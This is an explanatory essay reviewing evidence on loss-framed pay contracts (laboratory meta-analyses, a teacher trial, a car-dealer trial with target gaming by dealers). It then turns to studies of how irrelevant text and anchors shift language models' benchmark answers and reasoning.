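In records of court awards and house sales, it is hard to separate a number's influence from the severity of an injury or the quality of a house. The wording of pay is easier to test, because an employer can describe the same pay in two ways and randomly assign workers to each description. Suppose a job pays $20, plus a $10 bonus for meeting a target. The employer could instead offer $30, less a $10 penalty for missing the target. Either way, a worker earns $30 for meeting the target and $20 for missing it. Economists call the bonus version gain-framed and the penalty version loss-framed. Hannan, Hoffman and Moser (2005) used these amounts in a simulated business decision and found that MBA students chose to make more effort under the penalty.

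The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A worker who starts from $20 sees the other $10 as a gain, while one who starts from $30 sees it as money she might lose. Suppose a worker gives losses twice the weight of gains, and an extra hour's work would raise her chance of meeting the target by 50 percentage points. The hour's work is then worth $5 to her under the bonus contract and $10 under the penalty contract. If she values an hour of free time at $7, she will work the extra hour only under the penalty contract.

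Some employers pay the full $30 in advance and take back $10 from anyone who misses the target, while others change only the wording.

### Why the laboratory average is too high

*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) collected 26 experiments that randomly assigned equivalent bonus and penalty contracts. Productivity was higher under the penalty contract in 21 of them, and the average effect was 0.16 SD, but it depended heavily on where the experiment took place. The table gives these results and those of Ferraro and Tracy's own laboratory experiment, for which the interval is calculated from the raw scores.

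| Experiments | Average effect of loss framing (SD) | 95% interval | Median participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 | 114 |
| Laboratory-style task outside the laboratory | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 | 120 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 236 |
| Laboratory, corrected for publication bias | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 | |
| Ferraro and Tracy's own laboratory experiment | 0.12 | about 0.03 to 0.23 | 268 |

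The smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. A study with 114 participants, the median sample size in the laboratory studies, needs an observed effect of about 0.37 SD to reach significance, which is larger than the average laboratory effect.

Overlooking two little-known studies raises the average laboratory effect of loss framing on productivity from 0.33 to 0.52 SD. One appeared in a government report alongside many other experiments. The other found a slightly negative effect, but its title and abstract focus on cheating, and Ferraro and Tracy missed it in an earlier version of their analysis.

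The corrected laboratory average of 0.02 SD comes from trim-and-fill, the method that lowered the estimates for judges by about a third. The corrected average matches the field average, but its interval is wide enough to include a useful effect in either direction.

### A larger laboratory experiment

Ferraro and Tracy then ran their own experiment with 268 students at Georgia State University. The students counted the 1s in grids of 25 digits, for one four-minute round under each contract. The bonus contract paid 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. Under the penalty contract, students received $25 in cash at the start and handed back 25 cents for every grid short of 100. They could also take 20-second breaks, each of which paid 30 cents.

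Students completed 30.2 grids on average under the penalty contract and 29.3 under the bonus contract, a difference of about 3%. Critics usually blame inflated laboratory results on student participants, artificial tasks and observation by researchers, all of which were present here. If these features had produced the earlier average effect of 0.33 SD, they should have produced a similar effect in this experiment, but the effect was little more than a third as large. The study also had more than twice as many participants as the typical earlier one. Ferraro and Tracy therefore suspect that small samples and selective publication, rather than the laboratory itself, explain much of the gap between laboratory and field results.

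This is a reasonable inference, but one experiment can't establish it. The interval for their result overlaps with those for both the earlier laboratory studies and the field studies. The paid breaks also made the task more like a real job, so the setting changed along with the sample size. The target was also far out of reach. The best student completed 50 grids, and the average student had to return more than $17 of the $25. If students realised in the practice round that they would have to return most of the money, they may never have thought of it as theirs, which would have weakened the loss frame.

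Another experiment in the collection had a similar result. Its 853 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, encoded words as numbers for either 50 cents plus a $1.50 bonus if they reached a target, or $2 minus a $1.50 penalty if they missed it. The researchers wanted to reproduce the results of three laboratory experiments that had not told people the exact target and had found an average effect of 0.51 SD. When the researchers also left the target unstated, participants encoded an average of 41 words under the penalty and 40 under the bonus. With the target stated, the averages were 38 and 39. Neither difference was significant, although the part with the unstated target had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.51 SD.

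Even a real increase in productivity may not be worth having if workers dislike the contract. After trying both, 66% of the Georgia State students chose the bonus contract for a further round, 22% chose the penalty contract and the rest had no preference. The penalty contract added about 3.5 grids among the students who preferred it (95% interval 2.0 to 4.9) and almost nothing among the others. The students who preferred it were also slower than the others under the bonus contract, and the penalty only brought them up to the others' level. An employer who offered only penalty contracts would therefore put off most applicants and attract slower ones. Ferraro and Tracy also cite a study of factory workers who were more likely to quit after receiving a penalty. Researchers can't observe these effects on hiring and quitting in an hour-long laboratory session.

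### Factories, schools and car dealers

Interest in loss-framed contracts grew out of a field experiment in a Chinese factory. In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, Hossain and List (2009) described a bonus to some teams as money they could gain and to others as money they could lose. The loss wording raised team productivity by about 1%, and the effect did not fade during the experiment. The improvement is small, but rewording a letter costs a factory almost nothing.

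Hong, Hossain and List (2015), in *Framing manipulations in contests*, later made the bonus depend on how a team performed relative to its rivals. The framing effect was much stronger on this relative measure. Defects fell as productivity rose, so workers did not simply rush. But an employer mainly cares about total output, and the gap between two teams can also widen because one of them slows down.

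The estimated effect of prepaid bonuses for teachers shrank as more data came in. In a 2012 working paper, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion*, Fryer, Levitt and colleagues paid teachers in advance and asked for the money back if their pupils did not improve enough. Mathematics scores rose by 0.20 to 0.40 SD. The published version, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (2022), adds a second wave, in which the prepaid bonuses had no effect. Over both waves, prepaid bonuses raised scores by 0.124 SD and ordinary bonuses by about 0.051 SD.

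The framing itself added about 0.07 SD, the difference between those two figures, because the larger figure also includes the effect of offering teachers a bonus at all. A school that already paid bonuses could expect only that difference from switching to prepayment, and the second-wave results are a reason to expect less.

BenefitsPRO's *Motivating salespeople what type of bonus is best* (2017) describes a trial that Chung and Narayandas ran with the sales force of an Indian manufacturer. They found that bonuses tied to a goal worked better than unconditional ones. Taking money away for missing the goal did no better, although the managers had predicted that it would.

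The least encouraging result comes from an unusually large trial, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025). The researchers worked with a car manufacturer that paid dealers monthly bonuses for meeting sales targets. The manufacturer had read about loss framing and originally wanted to prepay the bonuses at all its dealers (Miller, 2024, *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses*). The researchers persuaded it to run a randomised trial first.

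Each dealer had separate targets for two groups of models. A dealer who reached 110% of a target received $700 or $800 for every car in that group sold that month, not only those above the target. The car that took an average dealer over the threshold was therefore worth $22,300 in the group with the larger bonus and $12,000 in the other. For the largest dealers, it could be worth more than $200,000.

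At the start of each month, 140 of the 294 dealers in the trial received the bonus for reaching exactly 110%, and they had to return whatever they did not earn. The other 154 still received their bonuses afterwards. Because the two groups sold different numbers of cars to begin with, Pierce and colleagues compared how much each group's sales changed from the previous four months to the four months of the trial.

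The prepaid dealers sold 2.3 fewer cars a month than the comparison predicted (95% interval from 4.9 fewer to 0.3 more). A second calculation gave a fall of 3.8%. Neither estimate is significant at the 5% level, but together they make it unlikely that prepayment increased sales by much. Sales of the large-bonus models hardly changed, while sales of the small-bonus models fell by about 15%. At face value, the estimates imply that the manufacturer lost about $45 million in revenue over the four months.

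Dealers differ so much in size that the fall in small-bonus sales, about 2.6 cars a month, is only around 0.13 standard deviations (SD). So the field average of 0.02 SD could also hide effects that matter a lot to a business.

### How a penalty can reduce sales

Pierce and colleagues think the threat of losing money motivated the dealers to avoid losses rather than to sell more cars. A dealer close to the threshold for the large bonus could steer customers towards the models that counted towards it and neglect the others. The researchers call this gaming, because it protects the dealer's bonus without necessarily selling more cars.

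Their model adds a penalty for expected losses to the ordinary value of a sales strategy:

value with loss framing = ordinary value − Λ × expected loss

The expected loss is the average bonus that the strategy would forfeit, added up over all targets, and Λ is the extra weight the seller gives to losses. Suppose a seller earns $1 for each sale and has a target of 10 sales for each of two products. She can sell 10 of each, or 9 of one and 12 of the other. Without loss framing, she prefers the uneven strategy because it earns $21 instead of $20. With loss framing and Λ = 2, she values the uneven strategy at $2 less than it earns, because it falls one sale short of a target. It is then worth $19 to her, so she sells 10 of each, for a total of 20 items instead of 21.

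The same thing can happen with a single product if one strategy is riskier than another. Suppose the seller can either sell exactly 10 items or take a gamble that is equally likely to sell any number from 7 to 14. The gamble produces 10.5 sales on average, with an expected shortfall below 10 of (3 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75. With Λ = 2, its value falls to 10.5 − 2 × 0.75 = 9, so she chooses the safe strategy.

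Loss framing can't backfire in this way when working harder is the only way to avoid a loss, as it is in most laboratory tasks. Someone counting 1s in a grid has no second product to neglect. Pierce and colleagues therefore believe that the simplicity of laboratory tasks explains part of the gap between laboratory and field. In List's terms, this is a difference in environment. Ferraro and Tracy's experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because their students also had one task and one target. Publication bias could explain most of the fall from 0.33 SD, and gaming could explain some of the results at or below zero.

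The dealers' sales fit this explanation. Under prepayment, fewer dealers ended the month just short of the threshold for the large bonus. Some sold slightly more of the large-bonus models and just cleared it, while a similar number finished well below it, perhaps because they had given up on that bonus and turned to the other models. Average sales of the large-bonus models therefore hardly changed. As in the credit card trials, the intervention changed the targeted behaviour without improving the final outcome.

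Pierce and colleagues also looked at months in which a dealer sold no more than half the cars needed for the large bonus. Such a dealer had no reason to neglect the small-bonus models, and prepayment seems to have increased sales of those models in those months. But this comparison covers only 11% of the monthly results. Prepayment also affected which dealers fell so far behind, so the prepaid and ordinary dealers in this subset may have differed in other ways.

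Caution is also warranted because only 24% of eligible dealers agreed to take part. The trial's entry in a public registry, *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (2020), appeared two years after the trial ended, so it is not evidence that the researchers planned these analyses in advance. They describe the model as a response to the surprising result. However, when the dealers swapped conditions after four months, the results from the second period also suggested that prepayment reduced sales.

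### What the wording tells people

Some changes of wording have had large effects outside the laboratory. Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2009), in *Are experimental economists prone to framing effects?*, tested one on people registering for an economics conference. Everyone faced the same fees, which were lower for early registration and higher for late registration. Some people read that registering early earned a discount, and others read that registering late carried a penalty. Among PhD students, 93% of those who read about a penalty registered early, compared with 67% of those who read about a discount. The wording made no clear difference among more senior economists.

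In *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?*, Homonoff (2018) compared two ways of discouraging disposable shopping bags in the Washington area. A five-cent tax on each disposable bag reduced the share of customers who used them by more than 40 percentage points, while a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had almost no effect.

Loss aversion predicts both results, but the tax and the bonus differed in more than wording. A customer who carries a carton of milk out by hand avoids the tax but doesn't earn the bonus. A tax comes from the government, so shoppers can take it as a sign that the authorities disapprove of disposable bags, while a bonus could be an ordinary shop promotion. News reports may also have made the tax better known. The study is good evidence that a small charge can change behaviour more than a small reward, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to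 framing.

The conference experiment is a cleaner test because the fees and deadlines were identical, but the two wordings might not be informationally equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense. "Penalty" suggests that most people register on time and that the organisers find latecomers a nuisance. PhD students may have responded to this information, while senior economists, who know how conferences work, may have learned less from it. Or the senior economists may have cared less because their universities were paying.

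Workers may also infer from the wording of a pay contract what their employer expects. An offer of $30 less a $10 penalty for missing a target suggests that the employer expects workers to meet it, while a $10 bonus suggests that meeting it is an achievement. Workers who want to do what their employer expects would then work harder under the penalty contract even if losses and gains affected them equally. Ferraro and Tracy mention this possibility and take no position on whether loss aversion causes the effects they measured. An employer could test this explanation by telling workers that a coin toss had decided the wording, which would remove most of what they could infer from it.

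Paying a bonus in advance changes when people have the money as well as how the bonus is described. The prepaid car dealers received an average of $37,395 at the start of each month, in effect an interest-free loan. A dealer short of cash could have spent it on advertising, so prepayment might have increased sales even without loss aversion. In Ferraro and Tracy's collection, the average effect was 0.24 SD when workers received the money first and 0.08 SD when they did not, but the difference was not significant.

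Researchers have had a similar argument about the disease problem, which replicates well in questionnaires. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will, in which case the two versions describe different programmes. Mandel (2014), in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?*, found that the effect disappeared when the problem said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". But Simmons and Nelson reported on the research blog Data Colada in 2013 that the effect remained in larger samples when they added "exactly". Ambiguity about the numbers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although the wording may still convey what the speaker recommends.

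### Published trials and government trials

The contract studies can't cleanly separate publication bias from the effects of the laboratory, because small samples, simple tasks and student participants tend to go together. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this problem in *RCTs to Scale* by comparing two sets of field trials. The trials tested nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or prices, for example by rewording a letter or simplifying a form. One set came from academic journals, and the other included every trial run by two large American nudge units, which design and test nudges for government agencies. The full data set contained 126 trials with 23 million participants.

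The published nudges increased the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the nudge units' trials. Both sets of trials took place in the field, so a difference between laboratory and real life can't explain the gap. The journals published only some results, whereas the nudge units' data included the failures.

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves, such as their subject and how they tried to change behaviour. The 70% estimate depends on a statistical model's assumptions about which results journals leave out. But even a considerably lower figure would mean that selective publication can create a large gap between two bodies of evidence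 from the field.

This makes Ferraro and Tracy's explanation of the contract results more plausible. If publication bias can inflate the average for field trials this much, it could easily have inflated the average for small laboratory studies of pay. A published field experiment may also be an unreliable guide to what an employer should expect, as the first wave of the teacher trial would have been for the second. Ferraro and Tracy suggest that journals are more willing to print null results from field experiments, which are expensive and unusual, than from laboratory studies. If they are right, the field average of 0.02 SD is less inflated than the laboratory average of 0.33 SD, but if not, the true field average could be zero or slightly negative.

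## Benchmark questions with irrelevant text added

A language model, unlike a judge or a car dealer, can answer the same question afresh with and without irrelevant text. The first well-known tests of this used school mathematics. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one sentence to each of 100 problems. One problem asks how old Jessica is, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence was about the age of Claire's father. When it wrote out its working, an OpenAI model of the time solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added statements that look more relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit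 smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but several models subtracted the small ones and answered 185. Adding such statements lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering.

These drops in accuracy probably overstate the effect of the irrelevant text. Shi and her colleagues chose problems that at least one of their methods had already solved. The prompt that scored 95% on these problems scored about 60% on the larger set they came from. Part of the drop is therefore probably regression to the mean, which would appear after almost any change of wording.

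Some of the sentences Mirzadeh and colleagues added also look as if they are needed. In one problem, the solver must work out what Liam should pay now, "assuming that" prices were 10% lower last year, and people expect to need an assumption given in an exam question. In Shi and colleagues' test, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Relevant numbers likewise changed people's valuations more than random ones did.

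In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems with precisely controlled irrelevant material. Newer models were still significantly sensitive to it, although training on strong distractors helped. On many other benchmarks, adding irrelevant text hardly changes recent models' average accuracy, but individual answers can change even when the average does not.

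### Measuring changes that cancel out

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on 1,690 questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions for experts, and SimpleQA has short factual questions. Before each question, the researchers placed about 21,000 characters of invented words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", which came to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

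Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten different texts. Six models answered without reasoning, which here means generating a long stretch of working before the answer. Reasoning can't be switched off in the other two, so they ran at the lowest setting.

For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the added text, averaged over the ten texts, minus its accuracy without it. For N questions, the three measures are:

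mean change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m questions with the lowest Δᵢ

Suppose accuracy changes by +0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0 on four questions. The mean change is 0, because the gain and the loss cancel. The instability is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. The worst quarter is one question, so the worst-tail degradation is 0.4. Zhang and her colleagues used the worst tenth, or 50 of 500 questions.

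Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero even if the added text had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Instability ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out, and the worst tenth of questions will include some whose accuracy fell by chance. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of answers from those given without added text, treated one set as if the text had been added, and subtracted the average result from each measure. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 6.7%, of which 2.1% was expected by chance, leaving 4.6%.

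Subtraction is only a rough correction. The researchers also tried a method that selects the worst tenth using half of the answers and measures the loss on the other half, so that bad luck in the first half doesn't inflate the result. This method gave a larger worst-tail degradation than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, it gave 29.0% instead of 26.2%. The corrected figures below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

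### Results for eight models

The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, with instability and worst-tail degradation after subtraction.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Mean change (points) | Instability (%) | Worst-tail degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
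| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its instability was 4.3%, so its gains and losses were each about 2.15 points. If 100 people each asked one of these questions after the irrelevant text, about two would lose a right answer because of it and about two would gain one. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most account for 88.3% of the total absolute change.

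GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that answered without reasoning. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, its instability was at most 4.9%, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2%.

Both high and low figures can mislead. The highest instability, 13.6%, was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, but its average accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, so the average alone would have shown a change. The highest worst-tail degradation, 53.2%, was for Mistral Large 3, also on GPQA, which supplied only 190 questions, and the figure is based on just 19 of them. GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered only 3.8% of those questions correctly to begin with, so it had few correct answers to lose.

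Which model is more reliable also depends on the benchmark. With the same invented words, worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro was 15.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 26.2% for GPT-5.4, while on SimpleQA it was 27.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 7.4% for GPT-5.4. Mistral Large 3 had the worst figure on three of the four benchmarks, so a very fragile model may be easier to identify.

### Different questions for different models

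The added text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The measured overlap between two models' lists of their 50 most degraded questions corresponds to about eight shared questions, compared with about five expected by chance.

Sampling noise can't explain why the changes on particular questions differ between models. When the researchers split one model's answers into two halves and calculated the changes separately, the halves correlated at 0.73 on average. The text therefore affects particular questions repeatably within each model, but a list of fragile questions compiled with one model is of little use for testing another. Even for the same small Gemma model, the changes before and after its final stages of training correlated at only 0.01. That training raised the model's accuracy on MMLU, an older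 and easier version of MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its worst-tail degradation from 24.5% to 40.7%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for features that would identify the affected questions in advance. Answers to questions that three other models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change. Answers changed more on questions that a model got right only some of the time, with a correlation of 0.21 between this uncertainty and the size of the change. Uncertainty did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse. Anchoring in people also grows with uncertainty, but the direction in which a judgement will move can be predicted from the anchor.

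### The kind and amount of text

Invented words isolate the effect of meaningless text, but users rarely paste them into a prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random web pages, and a chat history in which the model had answered 20 other questions. All three produced instability, and the chat history produced the most, perhaps because it looked most like the task. Invented words caused the highest worst-tail degradation of any type of text on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so whether they are more harmful than realistic text depends on the benchmark.

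The different kinds of irrelevant text affected some of the same questions. The average correlation between their effects was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, though measurement noise lowers both figures. A test with invented words therefore only partly predicts which questions a web page would affect.

Ten tokens of invented words were enough to change some answers. For GPT-5.4, the worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text lengthened from 10 tokens to 10,000, whereas for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with the length of the text. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but those of 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08, so a test with a short text would have missed most of the questions that a long one affects.

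### Reasoning as a protection

Letting the models reason before answering removed much of the instability. When Zhang and her colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. GPT-5.4 improved sharply when its reasoning setting was raised from none to low, but raising it from medium to high did not further reduce worst-tail degradation.

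The types of error may explain why reasoning helps. Of the errors that the added text introduced into GPT-5.4's answers on MMLU-Pro, 61.6% were calculation slips. One question required working out 22 / 2 + 9. In the published examples, GPT-5.4 first gave the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the added text. Without the text, it reached 20 in the explanation that followed and changed its answer, but with the text its explanation also ended at 19. A model that does the calculation before answering has less need to correct itself afterwards. Working step by step is less useful for recalling facts, and on SimpleQA it reduced GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation only from 11.8% to 7.6%.

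But irrelevant text can also make models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, either alone or after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
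| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Accuracy fell for all five models, although the smallest fall could be due to chance. For the two models examined more closely, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard problems.

The models seem to check their work less. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner after the Shakespeare, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. To test whether the added text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added text in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000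 tokens of it, and words such as "wait" and "but" became rarer. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned the plays only briefly, to dismiss them as irrelevant.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA when the question came second in a conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Irrelevant text also doesn't make every model reason less. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, on its high setting, used slightly more reasoning tokens when invented words came before the question, though the questions in their study required far less reasoning than olympiad problems.

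The two studies share one model and one benchmark, and together they show that the average loss in accuracy can vary about tenfold with the design of the test. In Zhang and colleagues' test, invented words lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA by 2.1 points, from 63.4%. In Rodionov and colleagues' test, text from Shakespeare lowered it by 20.7 points, from 78.3%, and cut the model's reasoning by about two thirds. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting, so the model had little reasoning to cut. The kind of text and the prompts also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

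Users and developers have some other defences against irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1% by having the model solve each problem 20 times and taking the most common answer, which multiplies the computation needed. Telling the model instead that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%. Rodionov and colleagues found that instructions and further training had only a limited effect on their reasoning models.

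### Inside the models

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traced how an irrelevant sentence interferes with an answer in five older open models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other words' scores stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third.

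The model still contained the information associated with Germany. The change came partly from a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. When the prompt included the irrelevant sentence, these heads took more information from it, and what they carried from the question supported the right answer less. Blocking about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from drawing on the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four practical tasks, and the models could still use helpful text.

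Related text can improve a model's answer without containing the correct one. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, the most likely continuations were about Spanish. That sentence gave no information about Argentina, but it showed what kind of answer was wanted. Such hints can't explain the improvements after invented words, which don't provide them. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that a tendency to copy words from the prompt explains their results, because the invented words hardly overlap with the questions or answers.

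### Real documents and longer tasks

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that meaningless text can change answers on benchmark questions. It is weaker evidence about products, because the main added texts were artificial, most runs used little or no reasoning, and the researchers did not measure any deployed system. They also tested web pages, which were more natural, but they chose the pages at random. A search tool returns pages that resemble the question, so its irrelevant pages are much easier to confuse with useful ones.

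How closely irrelevant text resembles the evidence a model needs seems to matter a great deal. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt length fixed and varied the irrelevant material. Accuracy fell most when this material had the same format as the evidence. Their explanation is that the right passage can match the question only up to a limit, while the best match among N wrong passages improves as N grows. In their mathematical model, the right passage's advantage must grow at least in proportion to √(log N) to maintain accuracy. Going from 100 confusable passages to 10,000 would require an advantage about 1.4 times as large.

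*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that a small share of misleading documents in a long prompt causes most of the loss in accuracy. Filtering out some of them usually recovers little, because a few remain. However, a document that supports a wrong answer is misleading as well as irrelevant, so these losses are not directly comparable with those from invented words or Shakespeare.

*MSA* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use because it takes questions from MS MARCO, a collection built from real web searches. Answers from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got visibly worse as the accompanying text grew from 16,000 tokens. The researchers were promoting their own memory system, which declined less, and another language model graded the answers. The decline is plausible, but its size needs independent confirmation.

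Shi and colleagues provide a small direct test of whether an artificial benchmark predicts results on more natural text. They also told models to ignore irrelevant information when answering questions about football reports, which are full of details that a given question doesn't need. Across two models and two styles of prompt, the instruction raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.4 points on the altered mathematics problems and by 1.0 to 2.6 points on the football questions. The combination of model and prompt that gained least on the mathematics problems gained most on the football questions. The evidence is limited to four combinations using old models, but it suggests that the mathematics benchmark was a poor guide to where the instruction would help most.

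Instability could matter more for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of files and error logs to change one line. If a task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time, the chance of completing the task is 25%. If irrelevant text raises one step's success rate to 90% and lowers the other's to 10%, the average is still 50%, but the chance of completing the task falls to 9%. Real agents can detect an error and try again, so the loss may be smaller. To measure it, a researcher could take logs of real coding tasks, remove irrelevant files from a random half of the runs, and compare how many tasks the agent completes. Zhang and colleagues leave how instability builds up over many steps to future work.

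## Classic anchoring and framing tests given to language models

Invented words and passages from Shakespeare change a model's answers in unpredictable directions. An anchor, by contrast, should pull the answer towards itself, and a frame should make one option more popular than the other. Researchers have adapted psychologists' tests to find out whether this happens in language models.

A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations, with a high anchor, a low anchor or none, and compare the answers.

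A researcher can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. Suppose a model assigns "20%" a probability of 0.6 and "60%" a probability of 0.4. Its expected answer is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the expected answer rises to 38. But 20% is still the most likely answer, so users of a product that always outputs the most likely answer would see no change.

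### Fjords, pelicans and slot machines

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' repeated answers to 100 questions. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, drafted most of the questions, and people checked the true answers and chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know. For 60 of them, the model first had to compare the answer with an anchor, for example by saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate the number. The other 40 followed an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

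For the comparison questions, the researchers used a measure called the anchoring index:

anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor)

In the original wheel experiment, the index was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. The wheel experiment would not have counted. For the slot machine questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the answer without the statement. The table shows six of the eleven models, and the last two listed reason before answering.

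| Model | Average anchoring index | Anchored by a comparison (% of questions) | Anchored by a random number (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3 | 5.0 |

The eleven models showed anchoring on between 22% and 61% of questions. Huang and colleagues put the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models are at least as susceptible as people. Six of the eleven are, but GPT-4o and both reasoning models fall below the human range.

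Some of these shifts may not be anchoring. Both measures ignore direction, so they also count significant shifts away from the anchor. For the slot machine questions, the researchers compared prompts with and without an extra statement but didn't test a control sentence, and even meaningless text causes instability. The questions were also deliberately unfamiliar, and people are more easily anchored when they know less about a subject. If the same is true of models, these percentages are too high for the questions that users ordinarily ask.

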